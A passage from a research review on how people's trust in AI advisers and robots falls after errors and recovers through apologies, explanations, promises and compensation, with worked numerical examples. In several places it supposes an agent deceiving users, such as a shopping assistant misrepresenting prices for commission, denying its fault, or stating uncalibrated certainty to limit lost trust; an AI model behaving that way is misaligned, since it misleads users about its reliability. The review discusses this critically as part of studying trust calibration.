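The second experiment also compared an easier task, predicting stock prices, with a harder one, predicting cryptocurrency prices. Trust after the error averaged 63.2 for stocks and 66.6 for cryptocurrencies, which fits the idea that people are more forgiving when a task is hard. However, the two tasks used different price data, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

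The label made a clear difference for stocks (66.5 for "AI" and 59.4 for "algorithm") but not for cryptocurrencies (67.7 and 65.5). Candrian and Scherer conclude that difficulty reduces the label's effect, but their data don't establish this, because the difference in effect between the two tasks was not significant (*p* = 0.122).

### Errors that users don't notice

These falls in trust depend on people finding out that the system was wrong. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after each forecast, as did Candrian and Scherer's. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can state false information as fluently and confidently as true. Without feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not adjust to the assistant's track record.

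In the Beta model, trust can depend heavily on how many errors a user notices. Suppose an agent is right 80 times out of 100, with the same weights as before. A user who notices all 20 errors gives them a total weight of 80, equal to the weight of the successes, so trust settles at 0.50. A user who notices only 5 errors and takes the other 15 for successes gives the apparent successes a weight of 95 and the noticed errors a weight of 20, so trust settles at 0.83. If these ratings are read as expected reliability, the first user trusts the agent far too little and the second slightly too much, even though both punish the errors they notice equally harshly.

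People can therefore show both algorithm aversion and overreliance. They may abandon a good forecasting model whose errors they see but keep trusting a worse chatbot whose errors they never discover. The difficulty of questions could contribute to this, since errors on hard ones are easier to forgive and harder to notice.

### Trust over many rounds

Trust doesn't change in one standard way, even when people get regular feedback. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read short descriptions of 21 fictional patients, along with an AI system's diagnosis and recommendation for each. For every patient, they accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then learned whether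 it was right. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong.

Each half of the participants saw a different series of cases. Both series began with four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | First case | Fifth case (first wrong recommendation) | Last case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 5.04 | 3.56 | 3.21 |
| Series B | 4.80 | 3.54 | 4.32 |

People gave the low ratings on the fifth case before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, so they must have been responding to something about the case or the recommendation itself. Over all 21 cases, trust fell by about 0.06 points per case in series A and showed no clear trend in series B.

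The study can't show why. The two series contained different patients, and the order of right and wrong recommendations differed after the eighth case. Series B also had a 45-second limit per case, and 25 of its 34 participants had more than ten years of experience, compared with 13 of 34 in series A. The result does show that trust doesn't always fall over a series of errors. Since the AI was wrong more often than it was right, the fall in series A was arguably the more appropriate response.

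Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also failed to accept 16% of the right ones, counting decisions that ran out of time as rejections. After the system had already made many mistakes, 53 of the 68 participants still accepted its correct recommendation on the 17th case.

Trust can also rise with experience if the system is accurate. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, the experiment with 20 criminal cases, people reported increasing trust in the accurate model over time, and their reliance on it did not decline. *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) used the same task and found that trust and reliance were both higher with the more accurate model.

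It is less clear how trust responds when a system's reliability changes. Choudhury and colleagues describe experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust sometimes fell even while a system was becoming more reliable, and was hard to rebuild after a bad start. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* suggests that this happens because people first encounter an improving system at its worst. If so, an early run of errors has a lasting effect that the Beta model's simple addition would not capture.

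Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. Kahr's 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Across its five studies, trust and reliance changed in different ways. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they relied on the system too much or too little for a while after its performance changed. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, and Kahr warns that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

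## Whether human-like agents keep trust better after errors

The main argument for expecting human-like design to make trust more resilient after errors depends on two assumptions. The first is that people forgive other people's mistakes more readily than a machine's. The second is that they extend some of that forgiveness to a machine that only looks or acts human.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

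The usual explanation for the first step is the "perfect automation schema". As Prahl (2018) describes it in *Mortal Versus Machine*, people expect machines to be rigid, reliable and consistent, and expect humans to be adaptable but prone to errors of judgement. Prahl combines this idea with expectancy violations theory, from communication research, which holds that behaviour that breaks an expectation affects people's opinions more than behaviour that confirms one. Someone who expects a computer to be nearly perfect should therefore follow its advice more at first and react more strongly when it is wrong.

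*Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016) reports an earlier experiment by Prahl and Lyn Van Swol on reactions to bad advice. Participants made 14 forecasts about scheduling hospital operating rooms, a task new to them. They got advice from either "an advanced computer system" or "a person experienced in operating room management", and in the seventh round the advice was bad. Participants with the computer adviser quickly stopped using its advice, while those with the human adviser reacted much less strongly.

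Before the bad advice, participants trusted the two advisers about equally. This makes the comparison fair, but it fits poorly with the perfection explanation. If people had expected the computer to be nearly perfect and the human to make mistakes, they should have trusted the computer more in the first six rounds. According to Prahl, most earlier studies found this initial preference for automated advice. The few that found initial distrust had told participants nothing about either adviser's expertise.

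Another possibility is that people expected the computer to repeat its mistake and the human to learn from it. That expectation probably also explains why Candrian and Scherer's participants trusted a rule-based system less after an error.

If people lose trust in an agent after an error because they expected perfection, a human face might help preserve trust by lowering their expectations. But if they lose it because they expect the error to recur, a face should help only if it makes the agent seem able to learn.

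In the experiments in Prahl's thesis, people also judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice. The difference was larger when the automated adviser had replaced a human. Prahl had predicted the larger difference, reasoning that the contrast with a fallible human would make people more aware that they expect a machine to be perfect. Companies often use AI agents for work that employees used to do, so this stronger reaction may be common in practice.

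In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Guo (2026) found that trust fell further after a human teammate's mistake than after a human-like robot's. Guo had expected the reverse. About 40 people built block structures with either a robot called Navel or a person secretly working for the experimenter, and the teammate made a deliberate mistake in the second of three rounds. Navel's human-like design may have helped, but the experiment had no plain machine to compare it with. A simpler explanation is that people trusted the human more to begin with, so they had more trust to lose.

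### Higher trust and more resilient trust

Higher trust after an error does not necessarily mean that trust is more resilient. The table shows made-up trust ratings for three agents that make the same mistake.

| | Before the error | After the error | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like agent | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Plain agent A | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Plain agent B | 60 | 50 | 10 |

After the error, people trust the human-like agent 10 points more than either plain agent. But they already trusted it 10 points more than agent A before the error, and trust in both fell by 20 points, so trust in the human-like agent is no more resilient than trust in agent A. Trust in agent B is the most resilient of the three, even though it ends up no higher than trust in agent A. Researchers who measured trust only after the error would wrongly conclude that human-like design had protected it. This is a real risk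 because human-like design sometimes raises trust before any error.

Comparing falls in points can also mislead, because people who start with more trust can lose more of it. In the Beta model described earlier, a failure that lowers one person's trust from 0.80 to 0.57 would lower another's from 0.60 to 0.43 if both people's initial attitudes were equally firm. The first person loses more points, but both lose about 29% of their trust. This could explain some of the difference Guo found. A claim about resilience is more convincing if it holds both in points and as a proportion, or if the agents start from about the same level of trust, as they did in the operating-room experiment.

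### Advice from a computer, an avatar and a human

De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) provide the best-known evidence that a human-like machine can keep trust better after errors, in *Almost Human*. To reconcile the social view of how people judge machines with the view from automation research, they proposed that people's response depends on how human-like the agent is.

In three experiments, researchers varied the appearance and behaviour of agents that gave participants advice. The agent was a computer, an avatar (a human-like computer character) or a human, and its advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better when the agent was more human-like. Comparing the computer with the human tests whether people are more forgiving of humans, but the comparison with the avatar is more useful for design because the avatar is still a machine.

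A gradual decline tests something different from the single piece of bad advice in the operating-room experiment, because one error from a good adviser may be a fluke but repeated errors are evidence of a real problem. Prahl cites conversation research in which people discounted a first bad impression, because it only made them unsure about the other person, but acted on a second one that confirmed it. If human-like agents mostly benefit from this initial doubt, their advantage should be largest after the first few errors and then shrink.

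De Visser and colleagues also found that the human-like agents had a larger advantage when uncertainty was greater, probably because people who can't tell how good the advice is have little to judge except who or what is giving it. Carter and colleagues predict that the effect of human-like looks will fade as people learn how a system performs. If so, human-like design protects trust most when users are least able to tell whether the agent deserves it, which is often the case with chatbots.

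When the agents in the experiments tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared. This suggests that a computer that responds to its errors in a human-like way can keep as much trust as an avatar, even without a face.

### A replication with foreign words

An attempt to replicate these results found little evidence of resilience. In Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they made their own guess, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. Everyone received advice from four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The recommendations were always right at first, then right about two-thirds of the time, then half the time, and finally never. (The abstract gives the second level as 67.5%. If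 the researchers divided the words evenly, each agent gave advice on six words per level, and four right out of six is 66.7%.)

Trust declined differently across the four agents, but there was little sign that trust in any of them was resilient. These findings are compatible because trust in one agent could start higher than in the others and fall further to reach the same low level.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect, though it would probably have detected a medium-sized one. With 60 people who each met every agent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two agents' losses of trust would extend about 0.25 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

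Several differences between the studies might explain the conflicting results. Each of Hapsari's participants met four agents that deteriorated in the same way. If the agents appeared one after another, people may have learned from the first that the others would also get worse, whatever they looked like. The replication also used a robot and a smart speaker in place of the avatar, so it didn't retest the comparison most relevant to on-screen characters. If its participants could more easily tell when the advice was wrong, de Visser and colleagues' findings on uncertainty would also imply a smaller difference between agents.

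Both studies included the human and the computer, though, and trust in the human adviser did not clearly hold up after errors in the replication either. This is surprising if people are generally more forgiving of humans. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that learners expect a language teacher to know the words, so a human teacher's error could be as unexpected as a computer's.

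The evidence for resilience comes mainly from one team, and a replication with a new task did not clearly reproduce the team's result. One replication doesn't outweigh three experiments, but two members of the team, Ewart de Visser and Frank Krueger, have since worked on an experiment that suggests the opposite.

### Why human-like design could make errors more damaging

If people respond to human-like agents as they do to other people, they may also feel let down by them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* describes a theoretical model of this based on perceived agency, or how capable a system seems of thinking, planning and acting. Giving a system a name, gender and voice can increase its perceived agency. In this model, when people see little agency in a system, their trust depends more on whether they trust its designer, but when they see a lot, they trust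 or distrust the system itself and its failures feel more like a betrayal.

In the model, human-like design could reduce trust at two points. Fear of betrayal could make people less willing to trust the agent in the first place, and an actual failure could then lower trust further. But human-like design could also raise trust by making the agent seem capable and benevolent. Because the model doesn't specify which effect will be larger, it is compatible with almost any result.

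Candrian and Scherer's results count against a simple version of the model. The INSEAD researchers expect systems that learn from data to seem more agentic than systems that follow fixed rules. Yet after an error, people had more trust in the system they believed could learn. However, the error was only an inaccurate forecast, which people may not consider a betrayal, whoever makes it.

The 2026 experiment involved more social kinds of error. In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours in a laboratory, where they talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and gave brief signs of listening such as "uh-huh" for half of the men, and stayed still for the others.

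Each man had three interactions with Pepper, which began with four minutes of casual conversation and continued with two tasks. In one task, participants chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for an item they had not chosen. In the other, they ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could then change their ranking. Pepper behaved well in the first two interactions. In the third, it interrupted people, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked participants to repeat themselves.

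After the robot Pepper started making errors, its influence over participants' decisions fell by more than half, and their reported trust fell sharply for both versions. Being expressive therefore did little, if anything, to prevent these losses.

It is less clear whether expressiveness made the fall in trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust declined faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. But *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) says that errors reduced both trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded. The abstract of the research paper, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), concludes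 that expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". Its evidence for this comes mainly from brain activity and hormones, and it doesn't report a larger fall in trust for the expressive robot.

When the expressive robot made errors, activity increased in two areas at the front of participants' brains. One responds to uncertainty and broken expectations, and the other helps people work out what someone else intends. In exploratory analyses, closer coordination between the two areas predicted higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding. Higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, and lower trust predicted that the robot would have less influence over participants' decisions. The researchers found these links only for the expressive robot. They infer that people treated its errors as social violations and the still robot's errors as technical faults.

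The evidence for this interpretation is limited because it rests on correlations, and only about 25 participants saw each version of the robot. With a group that size, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.4, so finding a correlation in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The errors also always came last in the main procedure, so tiredness may have contributed to the fall in trust, though both groups would have been tired. Further analyses that varied the order gave only slight support for the pattern.

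The role of oxytocin is uncertain too. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that small samples and failed replications have cast doubt on earlier research. Their preregistered experiment tested the hormone's effect on 359 people who were not inclined to trust others and found that it increased their trust, although the University of Zurich notes that the reason is unknown. The Pepper experiment only measured oxytocin levels, so the rise may have been a reaction to an awkward conversation and had no effect on trust.

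The results for Pepper may differ from the 2016 results because the agents made different kinds of errors. The earlier agents gave increasingly bad advice, while Pepper mostly broke the rules of conversation, in tasks with no clearly right answer. If people judge human-like agents by human standards, they may be more forgiving of wrong answers, which are ordinary mistakes, and less forgiving of rudeness, such as repeated interruptions. Chatbots can make both kinds of error, such as stating something false or ignoring what the user has just told them.

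No experiment described here compared the two kinds of error directly. The Pepper experiment didn't include a plain machine, since even the still robot had a humanoid body and spoke. The experiment also used only one robot, and all the participants were men.

### Trust that builds over repeated conversations

People who use an agent for a long time may come to feel that it cares about them, which could affect how they respond when it fails. *What's on your mind?* (Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2026) studied how this kind of trust develops. Forty people, mostly students and recent graduates, had three conversations with Navel, the robot that Guo also used. In each, they described a personal concern, drew a card with symbols on it and discussed with the robot what the card might mean for them. Navel was warm and expressive with half of the participants, using their names and referring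 to earlier conversations, and neutral with the rest.

Affective trust, here the belief that the robot cared about the person, rose from an average of 4.51 after the first conversation to 4.86 after the third (*d* = 0.37). Cognitive trust did not change significantly. Overall, affective trust was higher for the warm version (5.07) than for the neutral one (4.36). Cognitive trust was also slightly higher for the warm version (4.63 compared with 4.30), but that difference could be due to chance.

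Affective trust did not grow significantly faster with the warm robot, so the clearest effect of warmth was on the level of trust. Everyone also saw the cards in the same order, so trust may have grown simply because people preferred the later ones.

Navel made no deliberate errors in this study, so the results don't show whether affective trust makes people more forgiving. An error might lower people's confidence in the robot's ability without changing their belief that it means well, which would make their trust more resilient. Or people who have confided in a robot might feel more betrayed when it fails them, as the model described by INSEAD Knowledge predicts.

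Guo's experiment gives a little evidence on this. People came to see the robot as more benevolent over the three rounds, even though it made a mistake in the second. But the robot also apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better before the final rating, so familiarity may not have caused the change.

Ning's participants also became more certain of their trust ratings, including their ratings of the robot's ability. They could not check that ability, because a symbolic card has no correct interpretation. People who become sure of an agent without testing it may be slow to change their minds when it starts making mistakes.

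### When resilient trust is overreliance

Whether resilient trust is desirable depends on what the error indicates about the agent. Suppose an agent makes an error and then gives 40 more recommendations. If the error was an isolated slip, all 40 are right. If it was the start of a decline, half of the first 20 are right and none of the last 20 are. A user with fragile trust accepts 50% of the first 20 and 20% of the last 20, while a user with resilient trust accepts 70% and then 60%. Neither user can tell which recommendations are wrong.

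| | Fragile trust | Resilient trust |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated slip: right recommendations accepted (of 40) | 14 | 26 |
| Decline: right recommendations accepted (of 10) | 5 | 7 |
| Decline: wrong recommendations accepted (of 30) | 9 | 19 |

After an isolated slip, the user with resilient trust accepts 12 more right recommendations and no wrong ones, so resilience prevents underreliance. During a decline, that user accepts 2 more right recommendations but 10 more wrong ones, which means resilience causes overreliance.

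The operating-room experiment resembles the first case, because only one of the 14 pieces of advice was deliberately bad. If the later advice was good, people were wrong to abandon the computer. The experiments by de Visser and colleagues resemble the second, because the advice was getting worse. If people who kept more trust in the human-like agents also followed more of their advice, human-like design made overreliance worse. In the replication by Hapsari and colleagues, all four agents were always wrong by the end, so the right response was to stop trusting any of them. Trust in all four declined, which is a good result for calibration even though it did not support the researchers' hypothesis.

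A decorative face looks the same whether an agent has made a one-off error or become less reliable, so it can't help users tell the difference. Information about the agent's recent accuracy or the cause of the error could help. De Visser told George Mason University that trust "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized".

None of these experiments included both a single error and a steady decline in performance, so they can't show whether human-like design improves calibration by making people more forgiving only when they should be. Researchers could test this by having human-like and plain agents start from the same level of trust, then having some of each make a single error and others get steadily worse. A useful agent design would keep people's trust after the single error but let it fall during the decline.

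## Apologies and explanations after an error

After an error, an agent can tell users things that its face can't show, such as whether the fault is likely to recur. It can also say something that only makes them feel better about the agent. Both may restore trust, but only accurate information about the fault helps users decide when to rely on the agent again.

### What an agent can say, and what went wrong

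Researchers mostly study four responses to an error. An apology expresses regret and usually accepts responsibility, an explanation gives the cause of the error, a promise commits the agent to doing better, and a denial rejects responsibility. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples for a robot that delivered an item to the wrong room. A short explanation is "I mixed up the room numbers", and a combined apology and promise is "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again". Real messages often mix these types. In a longer explanation, the robot blames a smudged camera and adds that someone has cleaned the lens, which is also a promise.

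The effect of an apology or explanation may depend on the kind of failure. A robot whose sensor misses a hole in the ground has failed in ability. A shopping assistant that falsely claims a product is the cheapest available, because the assistant's owner earns a commission on it, has failed in honesty, which psychologists usually call integrity. They also distinguish failures of benevolence, or good will, in which an agent puts something else ahead of the user's interests.

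Suppose a robot that made a mistake and an assistant that misled a customer both say, "I'm sorry, that was my fault." People know that competent agents sometimes make mistakes, so the robot's admission reveals little new and suggests that it has recognized the problem. The assistant's admission confirms that it was willing to mislead a customer, which also gives the customer a reason to doubt the apology. A denial would at least leave some uncertainty about whether the assistant had lied.

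Evidence is mixed on whether apologies or denials work better after each type of failure. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) cites an experiment by Sebo and colleagues in which apologies worked best after a robot's competence failure and denials worked best after an integrity failure. But *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) notes that other research found the opposite. Even if denials do work after dishonesty, an agent that denies something it did is lying again.

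### Regret and stated uncertainty from AI teammates

Kox's thesis includes several experiments with simulated military missions. In one, first published in 2021, 66 people, mostly students, played a video game in which they had to get back to base camp while short of ammunition. A robot, secretly controlled by an experimenter, advised them three times. Its first advice was right. The second time, it reported no enemies and told them to move forward, and they ran into an enemy.

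The robot then admitted that its advice had been wrong. Depending on the group, it also said "I am really sorry", explained that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, did both, or did neither. Participants rated their trust before the error, after it, and again after the robot gave its third piece of advice but before they learned whether it was right.

In another experiment, 64 civilians and 65 soldiers watched videos of two house searches, filmed from the viewpoint of someone walking through the buildings. In each house, a drone scouted ahead and failed to warn them about a thief or a smoking bomb on the second floor. The drone then told half of the participants that a camera fault had caused the error and apologized for putting them in danger. It gave the others no explanation or apology. In one of the two houses, the drone also stated how certain it was each time it gave advice.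 The table shows average trust across all versions of each experiment, including those without an apology.

| | Before the error | After the error | Final rating | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the game (of 7) | 5.06 | 4.01 | 4.44 | 41% |
| Drone, civilians (of 6) | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 | 33% |
| Drone, soldiers (of 6) | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 49% |

Kox concludes from the game that expressing regret was crucial. Trust rose clearly when the robot expressed regret and gave an explanation, and the rise was almost significant when it only expressed regret (*p* = 0.056). An explanation without regret made no significant difference. In interviews afterwards, some participants said the explanation had reassured them, while others were uneasy to learn that the robot was working at the edge of its abilities.

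This is weaker evidence for apologies than it seems. The group that received both regret and an explanation had lost more trust before the robot responded than the groups that received only one, although the robot had treated everyone identically until then. People who give unusually low ratings tend to give more typical ones the next time, so some of the recovery might have happened whatever the robot said. The group that received neither ended up with more trust than the group that received both. The robot's response also had no significant effect on how willing people said they were to follow its next piece of advice.

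The results for civilians in the drone experiment give clearer support. Their trust rose by 0.80 points after an apology and by 0.34 after silence, and the two groups had not differed significantly just before the apology or silence. Because the apology combined regret with an explanation, the experiment can't show which part helped. Trust also recovered somewhat without any repair, perhaps because nothing else went wrong in the meantime.

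The apology had no significant effect on the soldiers. Some of them told the researchers that soldiers say "I was wrong" but seldom "I am sorry". That may explain the result, but Kox analysed the two groups separately, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

Stating uncertainty worked differently because it came before the error. When the drone wrongly reported that the second floor was clear, it gave its certainty as 70%. Before the error, civilians trusted this drone about as much as the version that gave no percentage, but afterwards they trusted it 0.43 points more. The smaller loss of trust was reasonable if the percentages were accurate, since a person who hears "70%" should expect three in ten such reports to be wrong. But a drone could limit the loss in the same way by attaching a modest percentage to every report, even if the percentages didn't match how often it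 was right. Among soldiers, stating uncertainty raised trust slightly overall but did not significantly reduce the loss of trust after the error.

An explanation can also prevent a loss of trust when an agent does something unexpected that isn't a mistake. In a third experiment in the thesis, with 82 people, a robot left the planned route to reach its goal another way. Trust fell when the robot did not explain the change, but stayed stable when it gave regular updates and a reason.

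### One explosion with two explanations

Most experiments that compare failures of ability with failures of good will use different events for each, so any difference in trust repair could come from the events themselves. Kox and colleagues kept the event the same and changed only the explanation. They had 44 students complete two virtual missions, guided by either a human soldier or a four-legged robot. During each mission, something exploded a few metres ahead of the participant.

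In one mission, the guide then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, and that it knew this had exposed the participant to danger. Participants rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5.

| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
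|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak sensor:** ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Deliberate choice:** ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Blaming the error on a weak sensor almost completely restored people's belief in the guide's good will, because it showed that the guide hadn't meant to endanger them. It recovered less than half of the loss in perceived ability. Explaining the error as a deliberate choice of a risky route lowered belief in the guide's good will even further than the explosion had. The researchers had expected this explanation to be better at restoring perceived ability, since choosing a risky route isn't a sign of incompetence, but it had no such advantage in the ratings.

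The guide that chose the faster route openly said so, so this experiment concerns goodwill more than honesty. The experiment also shows why a failed attempt to repair trust can be a good outcome. A participant who cares more about safety than speed has learned from an accurate explanation that the guide has different priorities and will probably take similar risks again, so it is reasonable for them to trust it less.

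People responded similarly to the human and robot guides. But only 22 people had each kind of guide, so a medium-sized difference could have gone undetected. Participants rated the human guide only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the robot 2.2. They saw the human as a character in a game, which may have made the two guides seem more alike than a real soldier and a real robot would.

### A human-like robot that explains its failure

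*The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust Formation* (2024) reports a University of Twente experiment that tested human-like cues and an explanation together. In virtual reality, 54 people carried out two military house searches with a robot that at some point failed because of limited ability. The robot communicated in either a human-like or a machine-like style, and it either explained the failure or did not. Participants rated their trust before the failure, after it and at the end.

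The human-like style was subtle, but participants rated the robot that used it as significantly more human-like. The style had no significant effect on how much people trusted the robot at first, how much trust they lost when it failed, or how much they regained afterwards. The explanation could affect only the trust they regained, and it made no significant difference there either.

This fits the weak evidence in the previous section that human-like design protects trust, and the result from Kox's game, where an explanation without regret did not help. By contrast, the drone's apology to civilians included both an explanation and regret. In the 2016 experiments by de Visser and colleagues, human-like repair largely removed the differences between a computer, an avatar and a human.

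However, 54 people are too few to rule out useful effects. One of the two features varied between two groups of 27, so the 95% confidence interval for its effect would extend about 0.5 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Kox also reports that virtual-reality studies related to the thesis had too little valid data because of technical problems and because some participants were overwhelmed. The Twente experiment appears to be one of these studies. People who are struggling with a headset and a treadmill may pay little attention to a robot's manner or the reasons it gives.

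### Blame and sympathy from an AI doctor

*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) tested trust repair with 512 people in China, using a written scenario rather than a real system. Participants imagined asking an AI doctor how much fish oil to take and getting an answer that conflicted with what they already knew. They then read how the AI doctor responded to the problem.

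The researchers varied three things about this response. The AI doctor blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for providing too little. It offered either factual advice about doses or sympathy. It appeared either with a human-like image or in an ordinary ChatGPT window. The failure was always the same, so the experiment can't show whether different failures need different repairs.

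Average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7 after the bad answer and rose to 3.88 after the response, recovering about a third of the loss. Every participant read some kind of response, so it isn't clear how much trust would have recovered without one. Accepting blame, offering sympathy and looking human each raised final trust by 0.2 to 0.3 points (*d* of about 0.2).

The differences between some combinations were larger than these small averages. Blaming the user lowered trust in the plain chatbot by about half a point but made practically no difference for the human-like doctor. Sympathy raised trust in the human-like doctor by 0.45 points but had no effect on trust in the plain one. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge a human-like doctor by social standards and expect a plain machine to take responsibility and correct itself. This pattern may not be general, however. Kox describes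 an earlier experiment by Taenyun Kim and Song in which human-like agents repaired trust best when they blamed themselves, and machine-like agents when they blamed something else.

Of the eight combinations, a human-like doctor that blamed the user and offered sympathy had the highest final rating, 4.38. A plain chatbot that blamed the user and offered facts had the lowest, 3.36. Each combination had only about 64 readers, so the exact order is uncertain. If the result holds up, it shows a risk in designing repair messages only to maximize trust. The best-rated response gave no reason to think the doctor's next answer would be better, and if the doctor was really at fault, it was also misleading.

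*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, sympathetic and explanatory apologies from chatbots and found that users generally preferred the explanatory ones. Users disagreed, however, about which kind was appropriate after a hallucination, when a chatbot makes something up. The study had no version without an apology, and a preference for one apology over another doesn't show that it restores trust.

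### A financial adviser over three rounds

In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) studied how trust forms and how it changes after an error and an explanation. Participants read scenarios and invested no money. In an initial study, 189 people in South Korea trusted identical advice slightly more when they believed it came from an AI system than from a human expert (4.79 compared with 4.44 out of 7).

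The main study had 294 participants who had invested in funds. Each read three rounds of advice from either a human or an AI adviser. The advice was accurate throughout for about a third of them, while the rest were recommended a fund in the second round that lost money. Half of those given the bad recommendation then read an explanation of the loss that mentioned a decline in the biotechnology sector, global interest rates and the risk of concentrating investments.

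The loss sharply reduced trust in the second round. Trust did not fall significantly further for AI advisers than for human ones, which counts against the idea that people punish machines more harshly because they expect perfection. People who knew more about finance reacted somewhat more strongly to the loss, and their trust then recovered more.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | First round | Third round |
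|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Loss, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Loss, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The figures in the table don't support Han and Ko's conclusion that explanations significantly helped trust recover and may even have raised it above its original level. Trust ended above its starting level in every group, including the people who never experienced a loss, so something else must have raised it, such as growing familiarity with the task. By the third round, people who had read an explanation trusted the adviser almost exactly as much as those who hadn't.

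The statistical test showed that trust changed differently in the two groups that experienced a loss. Since the groups had nearly the same level of trust as each other at the start and at the end, most of that difference must have been in the second round. The described procedure implies that people rated their trust before they read the explanation. If so, the explanation can't have caused the difference, and one group reacted more strongly to the loss, as happened in Kox's game. If people read the explanation first, it may have affected the immediate fall in trust, but any effect was gone by the next round.

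A single loss is also weak evidence about a financial adviser, since good investments sometimes lose money, so it may be appropriate for trust to recover quickly. The study can't show whether it was, because it measured trust and people's intention to keep using the adviser, not whether they could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### When the agent fails again

Most of these experiments included one error per agent. An apology for a first error can suggest that the agent will do better, but each further error makes that harder to believe. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises after repeated errors by a robot, and none restored trust to its original level, according to *When Robots Say No* (2025). *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity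 as its failures accumulate.

These results are encouraging for trust calibration. An agent that keeps failing should not be able to regain full trust through apologies and explanations, and the results suggest that people eventually give more weight to how it performs than to what it says.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes research in which trust fell more when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it had not responded to its first failure. The promise may have temporarily raised trust, so the larger fall doesn't necessarily mean that trust ended up lower than it would have without the promise.

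The Beta model described earlier shows how a promise can make trust fall further after a second failure. With the same starting values and no promise, one failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.57, and a second lowers it by another 0.13, to 0.44. If a promise persuades the user to give the first failure only half its usual weight, trust falls only to 0.67. If the second failure then makes the user give both failures their full weight, trust falls by 0.22, to the same 0.44 as without the promise. It would end lower only if the user also penalized the agent for breaking the promise. The promise also made the user depend more on the agent between the two failures.

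Compensating users for an error may work better than words. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes*, an online experiment, a robot repeatedly let participants down during a shared task, either by performing poorly or by acting immorally. It responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation or silence. Compensation was the most effective response and also made people more willing to work with the robot again. People could reasonably react this way even if the robot is no more reliable than before, because they lose less by depending on an agent that makes up for the damage it causes.

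### When restoring trust is justified

Kox argues that trust repair is most relevant when people have lost trust in an agent that still deserves it. But an apology can work or fail whether or not the agent deserves trust. An explanation can be more useful than an apology if it describes when the error is likely to recur.

Suppose a drone checks 100 rooms for danger. It is right in all 70 clear rooms but in only 10 of the 30 smoky ones. After seeing it make a mistake, a user accepts half of its advice. An apology raises this to 80% in both clear and smoky rooms. If the drone instead explains that its camera can't see through smoke, the user accepts 90% of its advice in clear rooms and 20% in smoky ones.

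| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 40 | 10 |
| Apology | 64 | 16 |
| Explanation of when it fails | 65 | 4 |

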